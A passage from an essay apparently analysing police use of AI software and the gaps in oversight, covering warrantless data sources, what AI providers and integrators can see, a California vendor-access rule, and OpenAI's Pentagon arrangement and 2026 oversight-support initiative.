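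The strongest objection to this comparison is that the legal checks apply before a detective opens the software. If police seized a phone under a warrant, a judge has approved the search, and it should not matter whether a person or a program reads the messages. This argument is good for a single phone but weaker for jail calls, purchased data and footage from public cameras, which police can often collect without a warrant. As Amodei argued, the main limit on police use of these sources was once officers' time.

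An AI provider is worse placed to fill the gap than a carrier, which at least sees the court order. If a detective types "Who did this man meet in March?", the provider can't tell from the question whether police had a warrant for the messages, or whether the man is a murder suspect or the detective's former brother-in-law. An integrator knows which department and case the question belongs to, but it also has more to lose if it reports its customer.

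Privacy rules can also discourage vendors from checking for misuse. California allows a vendor of report-writing software to look at police data to troubleshoot, reduce bias, improve accuracy and refine the system. The list doesn't include checking whether officers are misusing the software, so a careful vendor might decide not to check.

Providers can monitor use more closely if they insist on it in the contract. OpenAI says that under its agreement with the Pentagon, it keeps full control of its safety systems, the models run in the cloud, and security-cleared OpenAI staff stay involved. Those staff could notice things that Anthropic, by its own account, could not see. No provider has announced a similar arrangement with a police department, and a department with a few hundred licences would be too small to justify one. The exigent letters are also a reason for caution about company staff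 who work closely with an agency for years.

OpenAI does not want to oversee governments, and points out in its principles for national security work that it is neither elected nor an oversight body. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published on 18 August, instead offers official oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. The company also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind a decision made with AI, including officials' prompts, the model's responses and the other tools it used.

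This division of work is sensible because inspectors general and similar bodies have legal authority that companies lack, but it would solve only part of the problem for police. The initiative concerns national security, many cities have no police oversight body with the staff to use such tools, and the tools can examine only records that an agency has kept. OpenAI has also promised that the evidence and findings will stay with government officials, so it might not learn that a reviewer had found an agency breaking its usage policy.
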